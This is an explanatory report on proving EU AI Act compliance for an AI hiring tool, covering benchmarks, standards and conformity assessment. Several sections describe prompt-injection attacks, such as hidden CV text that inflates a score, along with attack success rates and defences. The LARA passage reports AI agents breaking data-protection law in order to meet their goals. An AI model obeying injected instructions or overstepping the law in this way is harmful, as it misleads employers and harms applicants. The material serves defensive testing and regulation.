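In a late 2025 test by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate after 100 would have been 99%. Some scenarios evidently resist repeated attacks while others fail quickly, so a provider has to measure the success rate over repeated attempts rather than calculate it from the single-attempt rate.

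At the time, Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* called prompt injection "far from a solved problem". OpenAI conceded that December that it might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

Models have since become much harder to attack. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that, on a newer Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 16.5% for the best model from another developer. The company also tested Opus 5 against attackers who refined their methods.

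| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no added safeguards | Scenarios broken, no added safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

A developer could correctly report the coding failure rate as either 0.56% or 33%. The zero failure rate for browsing is impressive, but with only 129 scenarios, the true rate could still be about 2.3%.

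Results from one setting also transfer poorly to another. When a related model, Claude Mythos 5, ran without added safeguards, attackers succeeded in 8 of the 40 coding scenarios but in 71 of the 129 browsing scenarios. The hiring company can't assume that a model that resists attacks in code will resist them in CVs.

#### Which defences hold

Defences outside the model have done better than instructions telling the model to protect itself. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks aimed at extracting secrets. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

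The hiring company's filter would be harder to write than that one, because code can recognise a secret in an answer, but a dishonestly inflated score looks like any other high score.

*AutoDojo* (2026) compared ten defences. Five of them stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks on an older, small model, but when the attacks adapted, only Progent, which restricts the actions an AI agent may take, remained effective. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) described how well such designs resist a strong attacker who knows the rules as still unknown. Its proposed test also measures how much useful work the system can still do and how often it has to ask a person for approval.

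The newest evidence for that caution comes from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), which found that more capable automated attackers still succeed against leading models that do well on public tests. Openly available models resisted the attacks poorly.

For the hiring tool, the best protection is to limit what a successful attack can achieve. The model that reads the CV has no access to email or other applicants' files. It can only fill in a form with dates, employers and degrees, and program code rejects any entry that doesn't fit. The scoring step receives only the form. An attacker who controls the first model can do little more than invent a degree, a kind of fraud that was already possible and that recruiters know how to check for.

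This design makes the tool somewhat less accurate, because a form can't hold everything relevant in a CV. Short text fields such as job titles could still carry an instruction, so the company has to test the complete tool.

### What a provider can honestly declare

The instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy and the level of cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that deployers can expect. No current evidence supports the claim that a system is "protected against prompt injection". The provider can instead report the attacks its testers tried and the results.

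| Item | Entry in the instructions |
|---|---|
| Version and date | Version 5.0, October 2028 |
| Attack | Text in a CV that tries to raise the applicant's rank |
| Testers | Outside specialists who knew the safeguards and could revise each attack |
| Effort | 50 attempts in each of 60 test vacancies, using 14 distinct kinds of attack |
| Language model alone | 12 of 3,000 attempts succeeded (0.4%), affecting 6 of 60 vacancies (10%). |
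| Complete tool | No attack succeeded in any of the 60 vacancies. The true share of vulnerable vacancies could be as high as 5%. |
| Effect on honest applicants | The tool sends 1.5% of ordinary CVs to a recruiter without a score. |
| Not tested | Instructions inside images, and attackers with a recruiter's login |
| Employer's part | Leave the file check on, read every CV it flags and report suspicious ones |

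The number of distinct attacks matters because a large total can be misleading. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that thousands of successful attacks may be one attack repeated. Testing 3,000 near-identical attempts would reveal little about how the system would handle a different attack that an applicant found online.

Some CV templates contain invisible text for harmless reasons, such as labels for screen readers, so a tool that automatically rejected flagged CVs could exclude blind applicants. The company should therefore check whether the 1.5% in the entry on honest applicants is spread evenly across groups.

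The instructions report the rates, but the attacks belong in the technical documentation, where authorities can examine them and applicants can't copy them. The declaration also needs an expiry date, even if the company never changes the tool. In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, every model's resistance fell as the attacker became more capable, so a result from October 2028 may be too optimistic by the following spring.

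## Where agreed tests and pass marks are missing

The hiring company set all its test limits itself: 60% for recall, 5 percentage points for the gap between men and women, and 70% for the share of planted errors that recruiters must catch. It had no official figures to use, because neither the Act nor any standard gives a number for most of Articles 9 to 15. For some of these articles, there is no agreed method of measurement either.

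### Four things a standard can supply

A standard can supply a process, which is a set of steps for the provider to follow in order, such as setting a threshold before testing. It can also supply a measurement method, such as the formula for recall and the rules for drawing a sample. A third possibility is a shared test set, such as 2,000 marked applications on which every maker of hiring tools has to run its product. Finally, a standard can set a required value, such as a recall of at least 60%.

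A required value means little without the other three. If each company picks its own test applications, a company with a poor tool can reach 60% on easy ones while a company with a better tool falls short on harder ones.

In the table, "none" means that no public scope, preview or contents list mentions one.

| Requirement | Process | Measurement method | Shared test set | Required value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
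| Article 9: risk management | Draft | Left to the provider | None | None |
| Article 10: data and bias | Drafts | Published for data quality, draft for bias | None | None |
| Article 11: documentation | Partial, in EN 18286 | Not needed | Not needed | Nine items that the file must contain |
| Article 12: logging | Draft | Draft definition of traceability | None | Minimum log contents, for remote biometric identification only |
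| Article 13: information | Draft | None for whether deployers understand it | None | List of contents, but no level of clarity |
| Article 14: oversight | Draft | None agreed for whether people catch errors | None | Two people per match, for remote biometric identification only |
| Article 15: accuracy | Begun in August 2026 | Published for classification, drafts for vision and language | None | None |
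| Article 15: robustness | Begun in August 2026 | Partly published, for neural networks only | None | None |
| Article 15: cybersecurity | Draft | Partial, in draft | None | None |

The few required values concern things that anyone can count without testing the system, such as reviewers or the items in a file.

The gaps in the measurement column are likely to be filled first. Portail Qualité lists an international series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, among the standards under development. The gaps for Articles 13 and 14 will probably last longer, because results there depend on the recruiters and their workload as well as on the tool.

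Shared test sets are missing partly because building them takes a lot of expert time. If a recruitment standard distinguished ten job families and needed 2,000 applications for each one in each of the EU's 24 official languages, experts would have to mark 480,000 applications. If two experts each spent ten minutes on every application, the marking would take 160,000 hours, or about 100 years of full-time work for one person. The organisers would also need a legal basis for using so many people's CVs.

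Pass marks are missing because setting them means deciding how much harm is tolerable. According to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, European standards bodies typically avoid such questions, and scientists have reached no consensus on acceptable error rates. The draft risk management standard leaves the criteria to the provider. Anyone setting a limit on bias would first have to choose between conflicting measures.

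### Article 15(2) and what the EU has delivered

Under Article 15(2), the Commission must "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies" for accuracy, robustness and other relevant aspects of performance. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. The duty is weak because the Commission has no deadline and need not produce a benchmark itself. Providers must still reach an appropriate level of accuracy where no benchmark exists.

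*Recital 74* links the provision to legal metrology, the EU rules on measuring instruments such as shop scales and electricity meters. Those rules do set maximum errors. An inspector can test a shop's scales with a certified one-kilogram weight, which is the same anywhere in the EU. An AI system that screens job applicants can't be tested this way, because nobody can certify a standard qualified applicant.

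According to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, it was uncertain as of April 2026 whether anyone was developing benchmarks under Article 15(2). None appears to have been published by early December. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has mostly studied existing benchmarks, and mostly for general-purpose models. In October 2025, it released six external studies on such models (Joint Research Centre, 2025), including Vanschoren's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025). Its *New paper in Science* (2026) announced an article, written with the AI Office, on how much testing the most advanced of these models need. This work may help the AI Office supervise model suppliers, but it does not give the hiring company a test to use.

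The EU also co-funds four testing facilities, one each for agriculture and food, health, manufacturing, and cities. Developers can try out nearly finished products there in realistic conditions. Each facility has a budget of €40 million to €60 million, and the total is over €220 million, according to the European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities*. None of the four specialises in recruitment, education or credit.

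TEF-Health, the health facility, is the most likely source of agreed values. It has 52 partners in ten countries, and its roadmap schedules reference metrics for data and algorithms in 2025 and 2026, followed by certification pilots. Published standards for AI in medical devices are due only from 2028, when the high-risk rules start to apply to those devices.

Article 84 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to designate at least one AI testing support structure. Under the EU's market surveillance law, the tasks of such structures include testing products for authorities and developing new methods of analysis. An authority could therefore assess hiring tools using a test that providers had never seen.

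### From the Act to model benchmarks

Researchers began to fill the gap in 2024. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) grouped provisions of the Act under six ethical principles from its recitals and translated them into technical requirements for language models. They then looked for an existing benchmark for each requirement. The tests for Article 15's robustness duty, for instance, included general-knowledge questions with spelling mistakes and paraphrases.

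They ran up to 23 benchmarks on 12 models, all since superseded. Overall scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.84 out of 1, and GPT-4 Turbo scored highest. Smaller models did poorly on robustness, and no model scored above 0.68 on diversity and fairness. The overall score is a simple average, so a high score for avoiding toxic language can offset a low one for fairness.

The requirements that resisted testing are more informative than the ranking.

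| Requirement | What happened |
|---|---|
| Human oversight | Produced no model test, because it concerns the whole system and its use |
| Corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome) | No clear technical definition or benchmark |
| Explainability | No adequate tool for explaining a language model's output or measuring the explanation |
| Suitability of training data | Test available, but suppliers did not release the data |
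| Privacy | Every model scored 1, because the test could not detect memorised personal data in any of them |
| Marking of AI-generated text | Every model scored 0, because none had a built-in watermark |

For interpretability, the suite measures whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. This is useful, but it does not show whether a recruiter would understand a score of 0.58.

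*COMPL-AI*, from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, describes a second version of the suite, now in preparation, which replaces benchmarks that have become too easy or that models may have seen in training. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, even on the same benchmark, so a provider can't show that its model has improved by comparing a 2024 score with one from the new version.

BNP Paribas has started to use this kind of evidence. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes the bank's dashboard, which scores the 12 of COMPL-AI's 18 requirements that have benchmarks. Of the other six, two (explainability and corrigibility) are assessed by named reviewers, one is covered by measuring the energy each test run uses, and three are covered by forms that staff fill in. The dashboard separates good scores from bad with cut-offs at 0.40 and 0.70, which the paper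 describes as policy choices rather than thresholds set by the Act.

A score can fall clearly within one band even when it is based on little evidence. In one review at the bank, a model scored 0.50 for disclosing that it was an AI, based on ten answers. If five of the ten were right, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%, a range that includes all three bands.

Other projects map benchmarks to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) sorted 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the model behaviour they test. Of the questions relevant to the code, on average 61.6% concerned hallucination and 31.2% unreliable performance. Despite the large number of questions, none concerned self-replication or evading human oversight.

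All these suites test models, whereas Articles 9 to 15 govern systems in a stated use. Two companies could build hiring tools on the same model, and a faulty database lookup could make one tool misread foreign degrees. The model's benchmark score would be the same for both. Guldimann and colleagues warn that COMPL-AI is not an official audit tool and that nobody should read its results as legally binding. INSAIT, one of the organisations behind the suite, nevertheless announced "serious compliance gaps" in small versions of DeepSeek's models, which a model test cannot establish.

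*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* derives checks for the whole system, which is the more promising approach. It breaks each legal requirement into smaller ones and links them to verification activities, drawing on standards and recognised practice. A provider can use this to decide what to check, but still has to set the pass marks.

*AIReg-Bench* (2025) provides a shared test set tied to individual articles of the Act, but it tests how well AI models assess compliance, not whether products comply. A language model wrote its 120 fictional extracts from technical documentation, and legal experts marked them for violations. Researchers then compare AI models' verdicts with those of the experts.

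### Why a benchmark score is weak legal evidence

Contamination occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 70% of a certain kind of problem, but was trained on 30% of the test questions and answers all of those correctly. It will score 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 70%, or 79%. If the pass mark is 75%, it will pass even though nobody cheated. A provider that licenses the model usually can't check for contamination, because it can't see the training data.

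In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) respond by rewriting 1,188 published questions from 19 benchmarks and counting only the answers to the new versions in their index. However, rewriting can change what a question tests. When a reviewer compared a sample with the originals, 83% still tested the same harm.

A test is saturated when nearly every model gets nearly full marks. In the COMPL-AI results, all 12 models scored between 0.96 and 0.99 on societal and environmental well-being. A legal pass mark of 0.90 would exclude none of them, but an authority might still find a pass reassuring.

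The most serious problem for legal use is that benchmark scores are only weakly related to the real task. The Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025) cites a review of about 110 studies, which found that many benchmarks do not measure what they claim to measure, and that some never clearly define it. Benchmarks for fairness and bias can give a false sense of certainty because people disagree about the right answers. Prandi and colleagues cite research in which models' general ability explained much of the variation in their scores on safety benchmarks. A model could therefore appear safe mainly because of its general ability.

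The Joint Research Centre recommends that regulators rely only on benchmarks with good documentation, clearly defined tasks and metrics, and regular updates. It also says that benchmarks should cover errors and unintended consequences as well as ability. A public benchmark can help the hiring company choose between language models, but it can't replace the test on marked applications.

### Fixed thresholds or the provider's own

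Fixed thresholds would make products comparable. An employer choosing between two hiring tools can't learn much from both having passed their makers' tests if one maker required a recall of 60% and the other 50%. Fixed thresholds would also make the law easier to enforce. At present, an authority that considers 50% too low has to argue the point in every case, against a company that knows its product better. Small providers would also find it easier to tell when they had done enough to comply.

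*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* concludes that uniform accuracy thresholds can't work across the range of high-risk uses, because the level needed depends on context. The paper gives the example of software that detects skin cancer, which should do better than dermatologists if it replaces their check-ups. If it only adds a check for people who would otherwise see a general practitioner, a lower level may be enough.

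Comparing the system with people doesn't settle the matter either, because someone has to decide whether to compare it with the average expert or the best one. The hiring company's 60%, for example, depends on whose recruiters took the test and how much time they had.

The other objection is technical progress. *The EU AI Act's Technical Tension Areas* urges standards bodies not to set requirements that even the best researchers don't yet know how to meet, and gives attacks on language models as an example. It is just as easy to set requirements that are too weak. A limit on successful prompt injections based on the best results of late 2025 would have been far too lenient by the following summer.

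These objections are strong against a single number for all systems, but much weaker against a number for one use. A value in a harmonised standard would also not be binding, because using the standards is voluntary. A company that met the minimum would still have to keep improving, because its duties under Article 9 would still apply.

Sector-specific values are therefore the most plausible compromise. A recruitment standard could set a minimum recall and a maximum gap between groups for office jobs, and let the provider set the values for surgeons and pilots. It would also need a limit on precision and a rule for combining results, since that rule can decide whether a system passes. When Emmerson and colleagues counted each item's worst result instead of the average, the scores of 18 models fell by 14 to 37 points.

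Standards bodies could start with a less contentious step. They could fix the test method, have an independent body hold a secret test set, and require providers to publish their results, without setting a pass mark. After two or three years, the committee would know what good tools achieve and could set a pass mark with an expiry date. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) envisages a similar role for technical sandboxes, which are controlled test environments that would generate data for regulators to learn from. The repository of tests that Tamponi and colleagues propose would fit this plan if part of it stayed secret.

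This would do little to resolve the disagreement over values. A committee that knew every tool's recall would still have to decide how many qualified people a tool may miss. But it would be debating a known trade-off instead of guessing at it.

### General-purpose models and agents

Systems built on general-purpose models are harder to test because they have no short list of possible outputs. The hiring tool either shortlists an applicant or doesn't, so a tester can count the mistakes. If the company adds a chatbot that interviews applicants, each conversation is different, and someone has to judge whether a question was fair. Testers increasingly use other language models to make these judgments. Emmerson and colleagues found that their AI judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. That level of agreement is good enough for research, but it leaves room for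 dispute when a company faces a fine of millions of euros.

AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in many steps, are harder to test. The company's next product might read applications, check degrees online, write to applicants and book interviews. Failures build up over these steps, as do gaps in the logs. If each step succeeds 98% of the time and any failure spoils the result, only about 67% of 20-step tasks succeed. Real agents sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, so the true figure could be higher, but nobody can work it out from a benchmark score for one step.

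The number of possible routes also grows quickly with the number of steps. With three options at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 routes, and 1,000 test runs would cover less than 2% of them. Repeated runs of the same case can give different results. An agent that handles a case correctly 90% of the time has a 43% chance of doing so eight times in a row, so one successful run is weak evidence that it handles the case reliably.

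In May 2026, the research foundation Aithos directly tested whether AI agents comply with the law. Its tool, LARA, put 12 models into simulated jobs in which they could reach their goal only by breaking a provision of the AI Act or of EU data protection law. The test covered ten scenarios, including one on human oversight, and more than 3,000 runs. The models complied with the law in 7% to 54% of runs. In one scenario, a team leader asked for an overview of employees' engagement based on their messages. Aithos classes this as illegal emotion inference, and every model provided the overview.

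Those figures are not failure rates for real products, and Aithos says that the results do not carry over to real deployments. The scenarios forced agents to choose between their goal and the law, a second AI pressured the agent and could read its reasoning, and nobody had told the agents to obey the law. Most of the scenarios also concern banned practices and data protection, not Articles 9 to 15. The three AI judges agreed with human reviewers 96.7% of the time, which means about 100 wrong verdicts in 3,000 runs.

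The method is still worth copying because it tests what an agent does with its tools as well as what it writes. The hiring company could build a copy of an employer's mailbox and calendar, fill it with invented applicants, and run each case at least ten times. It would check the final result and look for actions that must never happen, such as sending a rejection before a recruiter has approved it. Ordinary program code can block that email until the approval exists, and a tester can verify the block without trying all 59,049 routes, so the company should not rely on a success rate for such actions.

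## How a provider proves compliance, and what it costs

Before it can sell the hiring tool, the company has to complete a conformity assessment against Articles 8 to 15, which it can do itself. A company selling face recognition can't yet do its own assessment, because the standards that would allow this are missing.

### Who carries out the assessment

The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out the procedures for the uses in Annex III. Its wording for regulated products is out of date because the Omnibus has replaced it.

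| System | Procedure | Effect of the missing standards |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, such as hiring, education and credit | The provider assesses the system itself under Annex VI. | The procedure stays the same, but the provider has to justify its own methods. |
| Annex III, point 1: biometrics | The provider may choose self-assessment if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise a notified body assesses the system under Annex VII. | Every provider needs a notified body. |
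| Products under Section A of Annex I | The provider follows the procedure in the product law, which now also covers the AI Act's requirements. | Manufacturers can't use the option of avoiding a third party by following standards. |

The biometric group covers remote identification, emotion recognition and sorting people by biometric traits. Applying EN 18286, the only cited standard, doesn't let these providers choose how they prove compliance, because that choice depends on standards for Articles 8 to 15 and EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17.

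Article 43(1) does not specify what happens when the Commission has cited standards for only some of those articles. A provider that has applied only part of a standard must use a notified body, so it is safest to assume that a gap in the standards has the same effect. Work on the accuracy and robustness drafts began only in August 2026. Providers of biometric systems should therefore plan on needing a notified body when the rules start in December 2027.

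Under Annex VII, the notified body audits the provider's quality management system, examines the technical documentation and can test the system. It carries out further audits after approval. If a system fails because of its training data, the provider has to retrain it before applying again. For systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

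### Regulated products

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by four employees of Germany's accreditation body, compares the procedures in the product laws with Annex VII. It found that some product laws let an assessor examine the product without auditing the company behind it. Examining only the product suits a pressure valve better than a model that changes with retraining, because a single inspection shows little about how the model will behave a year later.

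The Commission's Omnibus proposal added the audit but dropped the rules on testing the system, so Jacobs and colleagues warned that some assessors might examine only the organisation. The final law largely resolves this concern because it keeps the rules on documentation and tests, and adds the audit and later surveillance.

The standards-based option is harder to interpret. Some product laws, such as those for toys and certain boats, let a manufacturer avoid third-party assessment if it follows the harmonised standards for its product. Suppose a toy robot uses AI to stop its arm when a child's fingers come close. Its maker may use this option only if it has also applied cited standards or common specifications that cover all the requirements of Articles 8 to 15. These do not exist yet, so the maker cannot use the option even if it follows every toy standard.

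Under another sentence in the same paragraph, manufacturers need not choose a third-party procedure "only because" the product contains a high-risk AI safety component, if the product law does not require one. The safer reading is that the manufacturer keeps its option but must still satisfy the condition to use it. A toy maker could argue that this sentence frees it from the condition, but the condition would then have no effect.

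It is also disputed whether such a toy is high-risk at all, because Article 6 covers only products that require third-party assessment, and a maker that follows the standards doesn't require one. Jacobs and colleagues argue that these products are high-risk, because the rule on standards in Article 43(3) would otherwise be pointless. A recital in the Omnibus supports their view by describing products with high-risk AI that keep the standards-based option.

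They also identify a gap that remains under this reading. Most custom-made medical devices need no third-party assessment, even in risk classes where other devices do, so Articles 9 to 15 do not apply to AI safety components in them.

### From evidence file to sale

The hiring company follows Annex VI, in the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

1. It checks its quality management system against Article 17 and its technical documentation against Articles 8 to 15. It also checks that the development process and the monitoring plan match the documentation. Annex VI does not require an independent reviewer, but the company gives the job to its compliance manager and an engineer from another team. They find one open failure: recruiters still correct fewer of the planted errors about women than of those about men. The company changes the screen and repeats the test with new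 recruiters. The gap falls to 4 points, within its limit of 5.

2. The managing director signs the EU declaration of conformity. This document identifies the system and the provider, states that the system complies with the Act and with EU data protection law, and lists any standards the company applied. By issuing it, the company takes responsibility for compliance.

3. The company adds the CE marking, which indicates that a product meets EU requirements. Recruiters open the tool in a browser, so the marking is digital and appears on the login page. It carries no notified body's number because no notified body took part.

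4. The company registers itself and the tool in the EU database before the first sale. A city council that buys the tool must also register its use.

If the repeated test had failed, the company could not honestly have signed, however complete its file was.

Nobody outside the company has checked anything at this point. Jacobs and colleagues note that Annex VI also does not require continuing surveillance of the quality management system, as Annex VII does. The Commission can move hiring and the other self-assessed uses to Annex VII, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Unless it does, the CE marking on a hiring tool does not mean that an outside expert has approved it. The marking also does not protect the company from product liability claims.

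### Changes that require a new assessment

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if the provider only updates the system for existing customers. Changes planned in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications.

| Change to the hiring tool | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| Quarterly retraining with the inputs and tests in the retraining plan | No |
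| A clearer label on a button | No, if it does not affect compliance |
| A language model from another supplier | Probably, unless the plan covered the replacement and how to test it |
| Releasing a model that finds 55% of qualified women | Yes. The plan allows only models that meet the 60% minimum. |
| Ranking warehouse workers | Yes. This changes the intended purpose. |
| Scoring recorded interviews | Yes. The first assessment did not cover speech or video. |

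A good retraining plan saves money every quarter, but it can't cover every future change in advance. A customer that substantially modifies the system becomes its provider and has to carry out the assessment.

### What prEN 18285 would add

According to DIN's *AI Conformity assessment framework*, the draft standard prEN 18285 specifies how to assess a system against all the Act's requirements, under either Annex VI or Annex VII. It is for providers of high-risk systems, but other providers can use it voluntarily.

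StandICT.eu's *AI Conformity assessment framework (prEN 18285)* gives a different scope from DIN's, aimed mainly at organisations that develop and run certification schemes. This matters to the hiring company because it needs instructions for checking its own file. DIN's scope fits the Act more closely, but a provider should check the scope of the current draft before buying it.

The technical report CEN/CLC/TR 17894 has already been published. According to BSI's *Artificial intelligence conformity assessment*, it examines existing assessment processes and their gaps, including the difficulties of assessing software engineering and data quality in AI. The report can help a company plan its review, but neither document can supply the missing pass marks.

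### Finding a notified body

An assessor must first be accredited, which confirms its competence. A national authority must then designate it and notify the Commission and the other member states, and only notified bodies may carry out assessments under the Act, according to the *Notification* page of Germany's Bundesnetzagentur.

In March 2026, the testing company DEKRA became the first body accredited for biometric systems under the Act, according to BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* (2026). The Dutch accreditation council granted the accreditation, but that alone does not allow DEKRA to issue certificates under the Act.

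A provider should look for a designated body in the Commission's public list and check what the designation covers, using the codes the Omnibus introduced. A body assessing face recognition in video, for example, would need code AIB 0201 for remote biometric identification and AIH 0204 for systems that process images and video. Agentic AI comes under a separate code for emerging technologies.

Notified bodies could also lack the capacity to assess AI in products. Those that already assess medical devices or lifts can assess the AI in them under their existing approval, if that approval covered certain AI Act requirements, such as independence. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. A recital limits this temporary power to 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the rules for products begin. The article itself does not state whether a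 body can continue while its application is pending. A device maker should find out now when its notified body intends to apply.

The AI Office is responsible for third-party assessments of the systems it supervises, such as a biometric system built on the provider's own general-purpose model. It must use notified bodies to carry them out, so its role adds no assessment capacity.

### Trial assessments

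A trial assessment can find problems while they are still cheap to fix, and TÜV SÜD, another testing company, sells one. Its certificate neither replaces the declaration of conformity nor entitles a manufacturer to use the CE marking, according to the company's release on PresseBox.

Regulatory sandboxes provide more useful evidence. The authority gives each participant an exit report, which market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take into account. A participant that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith also avoids fines under the Act, though it remains liable for any harm. The Omnibus gives member states until 2 August 2027 to have a sandbox running. A company that joined on that date would have only four months before the rules apply to hiring tools.

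Outsiders will learn less from these trials. Spain's sandbox included a simulated conformity assessment, but the resulting guides explain how to comply and do not report which participants fell short. Under the Act, an exit report becomes public only if both the authority and the company agree. A company whose hiring tool failed for women has little reason to agree, so the published reports will probably make compliance look easier than it is. Authorities could correct for this by publishing anonymous counts of failed requirements and the reasons for each failure.

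### What compliance costs

The best-known estimate comes from the explanatory memorandum to the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act. For an average high-risk system costing about €170,000, the supplier would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, a total of between 5% and 9% of the system's cost. Users would spend a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

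These figures were forecasts for an average system under an earlier text of the Act, and they depend heavily on what a company already does. A supporting study for the Commission, led by the think tank CEPS, estimated that the requirements would cost about €29,000 for a company that wasn't already doing any of the work. It separately estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain. The hiring company has only one product, so it can't spread that cost as a company with ten products could.

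The company's own tests suggest that the lower estimate is too low for a tool like this. At €50 an hour, the 120 hours of recruiters' time in one test with planted errors cost €6,000. If two experts each spend ten minutes marking each of 2,000 applications, the work takes 667 hours and costs about €33,000. Not all of this cost is due to regulation, because customers will ask whether the tool works and the company would want some of the evidence even without the Act.

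For *European AI Standards* (2025), Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 organisations about the coming standards. The interviews suggested that the burden on smaller companies would be heavy, and that putting a standard into practice would realistically take at least about a year. If the Commission cited the last standards in November 2027, companies that had waited for them would not be ready until almost a year after the rules began to apply to Annex III systems.

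Interviews can reveal costs that a model of an average system misses, such as the time a founder spends on compliance. But 23 organisations are too few to give a reliable average, and they were predicting the cost of standards that were still unfinished. Neither source measures what a company spent on a completed assessment under the Act. The hiring company can improve on both by recording its hours for each row of the checklist.

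### Work to start before the standards arrive

A provider should set up the quality management system first, because it is probably the largest fixed cost, every route in Article 43 now includes a check of it, and its standard is finished. A later standard on bias may change the hiring company's tests, but the company will still need someone to approve them and a record of who did.

Money spent on having experts mark applications is also unlikely to be wasted, because the company can calculate a new metric from the same marks. It should store the individual marks and test results, since it can't calculate a new metric from a summary figure such as "62.5%". Logs, supplier agreements and the retraining plan will probably need only small changes.

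The company can wait until the texts are final to match its records to clauses, but it should be ready to revise its limits. If a recruitment standard requires a recall of 70%, a tool built to pass at 60% may need a new model, which costs far more than a new form. Testing against a stricter limit now would show how much work meeting it would take.

More urgently, a biometric provider should contact prospective notified bodies in early 2027 to ask what evidence they will accept while standards are missing. If the standards arrive in time, it can switch to self-assessment and will have lost little. A provider that counts on self-assessment but turns out to need a notified body may be unable to sell a finished product while it waits in a queue.
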